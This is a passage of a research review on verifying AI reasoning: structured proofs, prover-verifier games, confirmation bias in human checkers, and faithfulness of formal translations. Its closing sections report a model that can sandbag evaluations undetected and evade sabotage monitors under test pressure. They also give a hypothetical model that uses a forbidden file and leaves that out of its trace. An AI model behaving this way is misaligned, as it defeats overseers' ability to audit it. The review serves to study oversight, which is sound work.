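Comparing the graph with stepwise text comes closer to isolating the effect of the links, because both formats have these features. With the graph, checkers scored 5 points higher on correct verdicts and 6 points higher on finding the step that contained the error. The difference in verdicts could be due to chance, and the graph also changed how the whole explanation looked. Stepwise text, which has no arrows, already gave most of the improvement over plain text.

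Students' ratings don't show which feature mattered. When asked about seeing one step at a time, 97% of the graph group gave a neutral or positive rating, compared with 82% of the stepwise text group and 57% of the pseudo-code group. These figures overstate approval because they include neutral ratings. Each group also rated only its own format, so no student compared formats directly.

The students also weren't weak verifiers, since all had taken a mathematics course beyond high school and the problems were written for children. Zhou and colleagues compare them to programmers who review other people's code, and argue that checking is a different skill from solving. That is reasonable, but the results may not apply to someone who couldn't have solved the problem. School arithmetic also avoids the disputes annotators had over whether entailment steps were valid.

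### Structured proofs in mathematics education

In 1983, Uri Leron proposed dividing proofs into levels to help students understand them. The top level gives the main ideas, and each lower level fills in details that the one above left out. Passages between the levels can explain why the proof takes a particular route. Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove the benefits he claimed, but later authors cited the format as if research had established its value.

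In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested structured versions of two proofs against ordinary ones. One of the proofs, taken from Leron's article, shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The ordinary version has nine numbered lines and begins with a fact about products that it needs later. The structured version begins with a plan to construct a number M with two properties that contradict each other. It then presents two definitions of M and rejects them, before giving a third and checking the properties. The fact about products comes last, after the argument has used it.

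The researchers first interviewed 18 students, 14 of whom complained that structured proofs jumped around. One drew arrows to connect claims with the arguments for them. Some students liked the summary at the start, but others couldn't follow it until they had read the details below. The researchers suggest that a summary helps mainly when the reader already knows the method. If so, the format may be least useful to people checking reasoning beyond their own ability.

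In an online experiment, 300 mathematics students from leading American universities read either the proof about primes or a calculus proof, in the ordinary or the structured version. They then answered questions without looking back at the proof. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
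| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Say how a claim is justified or used | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Transfer the idea to a new problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant. Structure helped with the summary of the calculus proof and hurt with the example about primes. Fuller and colleagues compared nine questions in all. Even if the format had no effect, nine independent comparisons would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant difference, so the results are weak evidence in either direction.

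The questions about justification are the closest to checking because they are about how the parts of the argument fit together. Structure gave no measurable benefit on these questions. But the proofs had no errors, and the students had almost no experience with the format. The experiment also compared a numbered list with a hierarchy, both with labeled parts, so it doesn't show how either would compare with continuous prose.

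Students' impressions were a poor guide to how much they understood. Some students given a structured proof read a description of the format beforehand. They liked the format much better than those who got no description (33 favorable and 21 unfavorable opinions, compared with 20 and 37), but they didn't score significantly better. Students also rated their own understanding about equally high whichever version they read.

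E-proofs are a different design, closer to premise links. An e-proof is a computer display that highlights the logical connections between parts of a proof and explains them on request. *e-Proofs* describes their use in a university analysis course. Fuller and colleagues report that, in a 2010 experiment by Roy, Alcock and Inglis, students who read an e-proof did no better on later tests than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than students who saw it in a lecture. Evidently, showing people how the statements connect doesn't always improve their understanding, although these tests didn't measure error finding either.

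### Lamport's case for hierarchical proofs

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1993) proposes hierarchical proofs for a different reason, to avoid proving things that are false. He argues that avoiding mistakes in a proof takes the same careful detail as avoiding them in a long calculation, and that hierarchy makes so much detail manageable. He thinks that Leron's proofs, despite their levels, are no better than conventional ones at preventing errors.

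His argument is mainly that writers who have to spell out each step may discover that one doesn't follow, and can correct it before anyone else reads the proof. In the argument about Ruth, a writer who had to justify the claim that she entered the archive might notice that the inference reverses the register rule. That would be valuable even if readers were no better at finding the remaining errors.

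Lamport relies on his own experience with the method rather than on a controlled experiment. His experience is relevant, but he is an expert who chose to write this way. He also reports that most mathematicians, when they first see such a proof, object that they don't want to read all the details. The hierarchy lets them stop at the upper levels, but then they won't find errors lower down.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

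Another approach trains the model to write clearly and leaves the format open. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* used a small model as a stand-in for human readers during training. Each round had two stages:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, called the prover, practiced two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did so.

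The next verifier also trained on the prover's latest solutions, so it learned to recognize more kinds of misleading solutions. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of that size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

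To test whether people benefited, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school problem, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgments on a roughly equal mix of correct and wrong solutions. This balance makes the results more informative than those of Zhou and colleagues.

When the researchers trained the prover only to reach correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People took longer to judge them and, according to OpenAI's *Prover verifier games improve legibility*, made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions. With the two-role training, people judged solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. However, this prover solved fewer problems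 than the one trained only for correct answers.

This is good evidence that the way a model writes affects how well people can check it, and that a small model can partly stand in for people during training. It doesn't show which features of the writing helped. The training didn't require steps or premises, though the helpful solutions became better organized. The contractors judged whole solutions and didn't have to locate an error. They had only 45 seconds, so some of their improvement may have come from being able to finish reading.

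In one of the sneaky solutions, two friends have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons and calculates each person's share of the cost. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons would be enough. The later calculations follow correctly from the four gallons. A person who checked the division separately would probably catch the mistake, but a hurried reader could easily miss it.

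People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as training went on, but the evidence comes from a weak pilot study. Ten people judged the solutions over about a month, starting with those from the earliest rounds. The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue alone could have made people less accurate on the later solutions.

### People who know what the model concluded

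People who check a model's reasoning usually also see its conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects judgment. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions were about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could answer them unaided.

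In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to the model and then revised their answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The conversations helped, but people would have done slightly better by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

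In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from the replies, or did both. In another 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong.

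People had much more time in the second study. Each of 106 freelancers judged 48 answers written by GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written. For a translation into Lojban, the list included questions about the exact meaning of each disputed word. This resembles step-by-step checking because it divides an answer into claims that a person can look up one at a time.

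The lists of suggested questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful, so better lists might have helped. A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 of the others, but the group is too small to show that ignoring the model is a good strategy.

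After people did their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that finding support for any claim in an answer may have made people trust its conclusion.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, though. Suppose a wrong answer contains ten claims, one of them false, and a person checks three at random. All three will be true 70% of the time. If the model is right in 75% of cases, three successful checks should raise confidence in its answer from 75% to about 81%. A careful person would therefore often become more confident in a wrong answer too. The mistake would be to become much more than 81% confident, or to forget that one false claim can make the conclusion wrong. A format that shows nine good steps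 before the bad one could encourage this mistake.

Help from a model can work better when it points to a specific flaw. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. However, comparing a summary with its source is easier than checking a long argument, and finding more flaws doesn't show how often people also accepted false criticisms.

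Recchia and colleagues also questioned an encouraging result from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people working with a model answered hard questions better than either did alone. In the reanalysis, people who exchanged more than one message with the model about a factual question were less likely to get it right. Participants may have succeeded mostly by answering when they knew the subject and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy requires no skill at checking reasoning, and it becomes less useful as models surpass the knowledge of the people who check them.

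### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave people both a long free-form trace and a premise-linked version of the same reasoning. DeltaBench's annotators read long traces, but GPT-4 had first grouped the text into sections, and nobody annotated the ungrouped originals for comparison.

A direct test could use traces of several thousand words, half of them sound and half with a known error. One group would read the original text, a second would read it with numbered steps, and a third would read the same steps with their premises cited. The readers would have to be unable to solve the problems themselves. The researchers would record the errors each reader located, the false alarms and the time taken. Color, summaries and navigation would have to be the same in every version.

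Preparing the versions would be the hard part. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes a separate rewriting model that could produce them, but it might correct the error in a faulty argument or add another. Someone would have to check that each version still contained the same error before any reader saw it.

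## Errors and information that step-by-step checking leaves out

A checker could judge every step correctly and still approve a bad argument, because some faults don't lie in any single inference. This would be true even if a model could rewrite a free-form trace as premise-conclusion steps without changing its meaning. In practice, rewriting also changes arguments and removes text that might show how the model reached its answer.

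### Bad arguments made of good steps

The simplest case is a false premise. Adding the rule that only visitors to the archive sign the register makes all four steps in the argument about Ruth valid. But if the letter spent Monday in a conservator's workshop, fact A is false and the argument doesn't prove its conclusion. A checker that checks only whether each conclusion follows will still pass every step. Reading the whole argument helps only if the reader knows where the letter was, or if another passage conflicts with fact A. Otherwise the facts need a separate check, which Entailer's premise scores are meant to provide.

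An argument can also omit a case. Take this proof that n² ≥ n for every real number n:

1. If n ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n.
2. If n ≤ 0, then n² ≥ 0 ≥ n.
3. The claim holds in both cases, so it holds for every n.

Steps 1 and 2 are fine, but the claim fails for n = 0.5, whose square is 0.25. A careful step-by-step checker can catch this at step 3 by checking whether the two cases cover every number. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of competition proofs with a label for each step, similarly has annotators mark an omitted case as an error in the step that states the result. In its toy example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for whole numbers. Annotators mark the conclusion of that case as wrong. The split also leaves out zero, which a checker looking only at the positive case would have no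 reason to notice.

Omissions are harder to catch in practical arguments, which often include no claim that everything relevant was considered. Suppose a model generates this argument: a patient has a certain infection, penicillin treats it, so the patient should take penicillin. The patient's medical record also lists a penicillin allergy, which no step cites. A checker who sees only the cited premises can't find this omission, and one who reads the whole argument can find it only if they also have the record.

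A word can change its meaning between steps:

1. The letter was on display in the archive, so it was public.
2. Anyone may reprint a public document.
3. Anyone may reprint the letter.

In step 1, "public" means that people could look at the letter, but in step 2 it means that nobody holds the copyright. A checker who sees only the words "the letter was public" and the rule in step 2 will pass step 3. Someone who reads the whole solution can see how step 1 used the word, although in a long argument the two uses may be many pages apart.

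Finally, a proof can be valid but prove the wrong claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from translation into Lean. The intended theorem is that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, attains its maximum, meaning that there is some point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a translator swaps the order of "some point x" and "every point y", the claim becomes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high as at y. That is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and it doesn't establish that there is a maximum. Finding the error requires comparing the translated claim with the original question, which a whole-solution reader can do if it has the question and a step-by-step system can do with one extra query.

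Obfuscated arguments are a different problem, because their flaw does lie in a particular claim, but nobody can tell which.

### Adding a check of the whole argument

The best defense of step-by-step checking is that it can be combined with a check of the whole proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for research mathematics that divides a proof into linked sections. A local reviewer checks each section against the finished sections it depends on. A global verifier, which also has the local reviews, then reads the original problem and the complete proof as one argument. It looks for results used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change partway through, omitted cases and a conclusion that doesn't match the problem. The system rejects the proof for a single concrete fatal defect, however many reviews approve it.

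Lin and colleagues' results for the whole system don't show how much the global verifier adds, but another of their experiments suggests that reading complete proofs can be useful even after local checks. They ran the system with each of two Gemini models on 300 theorems from computer science papers, and each model proved about 55%. Gemini 3.7 Flash then judged each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's complete proofs eight times. If at least five judgments were favorable, the researchers submitted that proof, and otherwise they submitted Flash's own. This raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 64.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier made the choice. Choosing a correct proof whenever either model had one would have given 77.3%. An automated grader decided which proofs were correct. Its reported accuracy of over 90% comes from the 100 proofs that its developers used to tune it, so it may be less accurate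 on others.

Seeing the whole proof also helps a checker decide which gaps matter. A checker that sees only one step has no information about how later steps use it, and may reject a good proof over a harmless gap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells its checker to ignore typos and routine algebra, but to flag serious gaps in steps that the rest of the proof depends on, such as an induction with no base case or an appeal to a symmetry that doesn't hold. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly separates fatal errors from recoverable ones, which don't necessarily invalidate the proof.

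There is little data on which kinds of error each method misses. The closest comparison is in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). In their method, a language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its premises, a conclusion and a short proof in ordinary language. Each module is checked in a separate query, and a final query is used to review all the objections and determine which ones count.

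With GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of the 24 errors that expert referees had identified in 16 research-level proofs in a single run, while a direct reading of the original proofs found 54%. That is a difference of only about three errors, and precision was about the same. Both methods also separately checked whether the proof addressed the assigned problem. On the 200 proofs in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs, but raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof with modules. The main results don't separate omitted cases or shifting definitions from other errors.

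GPT-5.4 mini did better than the baseline when it read the complete rewritten proof in one query, without separate checks. The structure itself therefore seems to help, although rewriting also gives the model an extra pass through the proof. Separate checks improved the results further.

The rewriting can also expose a change of meaning. In one olympiad solution, an early proposition showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set could contain 1 and −2. The module for the lemma put the exact proposition beside the claim that relied on it, and the checker caught the mismatch.

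### What a rewrite can change

If the rewriting model had corrected that lemma, the checker could not have found the error. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have the model compare its rewrite with the original and fix any differences. Leaving out this comparison made the results worse.

The best evidence about faulty rewrites comes from translation into formal languages, because a program can test the result. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct ProcessBench solutions and had a language model alter each slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean. If a prover can prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator has almost certainly changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call *silent correction*.

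In one case, the altered step started from 3ˣ = 5 and reached 51 instead of the original 45. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the wrong result became provable. Kimina had given x the right type when it translated the correct version.

All four specialized translators made many silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, made the most on the three harder collections. This may be because developers train such models to produce Lean that a prover can prove. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made considerably fewer.

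Translators seem to do worse with complete proofs. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number or symbol in a proof and checked whether the translation kept the change. When they changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", the system ProofBridge still wrote 2². Five of the seven models kept the change in an average of 6.3% of the outputs that could be classified. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built for translating proofs, averaged 41.8% and 26.1%.

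Gui and colleagues also deleted the justification for a step but kept its result. On one set of competition problems, the models filled the gap with their own reasoning in 57–86% of classifiable outputs. A verifier who saw only the translation could therefore approve an argument that was not in the source text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro undid more than 90% of these number and symbol changes, although it was among the most faithful translators in the single-step experiment. That experiment required it to state each step in Lean without proving it, whereas Gui and colleagues gave it the whole theorem and proof and asked for Lean code that compiles. The surrounding text may have made the intended value easy to guess, and the request for working code may have encouraged the model to use it. Translating one step at a time may therefore preserve errors better, but the two experiments differ in too many ways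 to be sure.

Translating a proof can remove its mistakes even when the system is explicitly told to keep them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean under such an instruction. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). One common cause was that an error prevented the Lean statement from compiling, so the system kept revising the statement until the error was gone. Another was that the system turned students' vague statements into stronger claims.

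Adding an assumption is sometimes right. The theorem about maximums is technically false for an empty set, so the translation that *The Faithfulness Gap* calls faithful adds the condition that the set isn't empty, as most mathematicians would. But an added assumption can just as easily make a bad inference valid, and a translator has to guess which additions the author would accept.

A rewrite can also omit a step's dependency on an earlier one. If the earlier step is faulty, a later conclusion that relies on it will seem unaffected by the fault. Models can often identify the dependencies in correct solutions, with 94–100% accuracy in a manual check by Cornish and colleagues. *ProofFlow* (2025) reports that 53.3% of translated steps were free of errors when the translator received only the statements each step depends on, compared with 42.8% when it received all the earlier statements. In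 the second case, the formal proof often relied on different statements from the original.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues that a formal version of a proof should follow the original route to the conclusion, so that any gap in the argument stays visible. A verifier needs this standard, which is stricter than producing some valid proof of the same theorem.

### How VeriCoT finds missing premises

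Arguments outside mathematics leave out many premises that everybody takes for granted. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tries to supply them. The method translates each step into logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step follows from what the argument has already established. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tests the step again with that premise.

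In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. It then finds a rule in the source document that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits, and the solver confirms that Charlie qualifies.

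Feng and colleagues write that the added premise would contradict a claim that Charlie is at most 15. Strictly, the two are compatible because the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, so the solver should classify the claim as unsupported. A person would call the claim wrong because they also know that Charlie must be at least 17, which the translation leaves out.

A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, if VeriCoT can't find enough support for it, or if VeriCoT can't translate it. The table shows how many chains of thought passed when VeriCoT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

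| Material | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

VeriCoT rejects most chains, including about three-quarters or more of those on realistic material. On the biomedical questions, passing is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Some rejected chains with correct answers surely contain bad reasoning, but the results don't show how many.

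A version that couldn't add premises passed only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the chains, so most of the chains that the full method passed needed premises their author had left out. Adding premises is the method's main strength, but it is also the main danger because, as with LogicTrack, an added rule about who signs the register could make the solver accept the bad step about Ruth.

A language model can optionally check whether each added premise is acceptable. It accepted 84–93% of the commonsense premises but judged only 77–81% of them necessary. A person can also read the list of premises and object to any of them.

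Unsupported steps are the most common failure. In one artificial puzzle, a mouse eats a tiger, and the reasoning chain adds that nothing else eats anything. VeriCoT correctly rejects this claim because the puzzle also states that a rabbit eats a dog, but the conclusion didn't depend on the claim. In a biomedical example, the chain states that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules up to a given weight, and later that much heavier drugs can pass through them. Because the solver keeps all earlier statements, it can detect this conflict even if the later step doesn't cite the weight limit.

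Translation fails when the logic cannot express a step. One tax-law chain contained the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", a possibility that the logic could not express. After feedback that the step had failed, the model deleted the remark, and the chain passed. Across the three datasets, such revisions raised the pass rates to between 25% and 60% but changed the accuracy of the answers by less than two percentage points.

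### Checking the conclusion and watching the reasoner

The deleted remark wasn't needed for the conclusion, but a lawyer reading the argument might have wanted to see it. Overseers often want to know more than whether a conclusion follows. They may want to know how a system reached it, what the system was unsure about and what it was trying to do.

Suppose a model finds the answer to a test problem in a file it wasn't allowed to open, then writes a correct proof. A verifier should pass every step, and the proof is good evidence for the answer. But the proof doesn't describe how the model found it. The free-form trace might mention the file, but a model rewriting the trace would probably leave that out because no conclusion depends on it.

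A major advantage of structured proofs for checking answers is that they don't have to record how the model reached its answer. The model can write the proof afterward, or a different model can, and a sound argument from true premises is equally good either way. However, the proof may reveal nothing about the system's aims.

It is uncertain whether free-form traces reveal the errors and information that step-by-step checking leaves out. The traces can be hard to read, and better reasoners don't necessarily write traces that weaker models can follow. They can also be unfaithful, as Anthropic warned in 2025. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile".

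OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

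These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also reports that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, the company concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. OpenAI is reporting on its own model, although a company has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

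Changes in model design could make traces even less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing it down. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

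Free-form traces are most useful when kept alongside the structured version, so that a checker can see whether the rewriting model repaired a flaw or dropped a caveat. This comparison works even if the trace is unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning, because it is between two written arguments. The trace may also contain signs of what the model was trying to do. A suspicious passage is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of good intentions, especially if the model can control what it writes.
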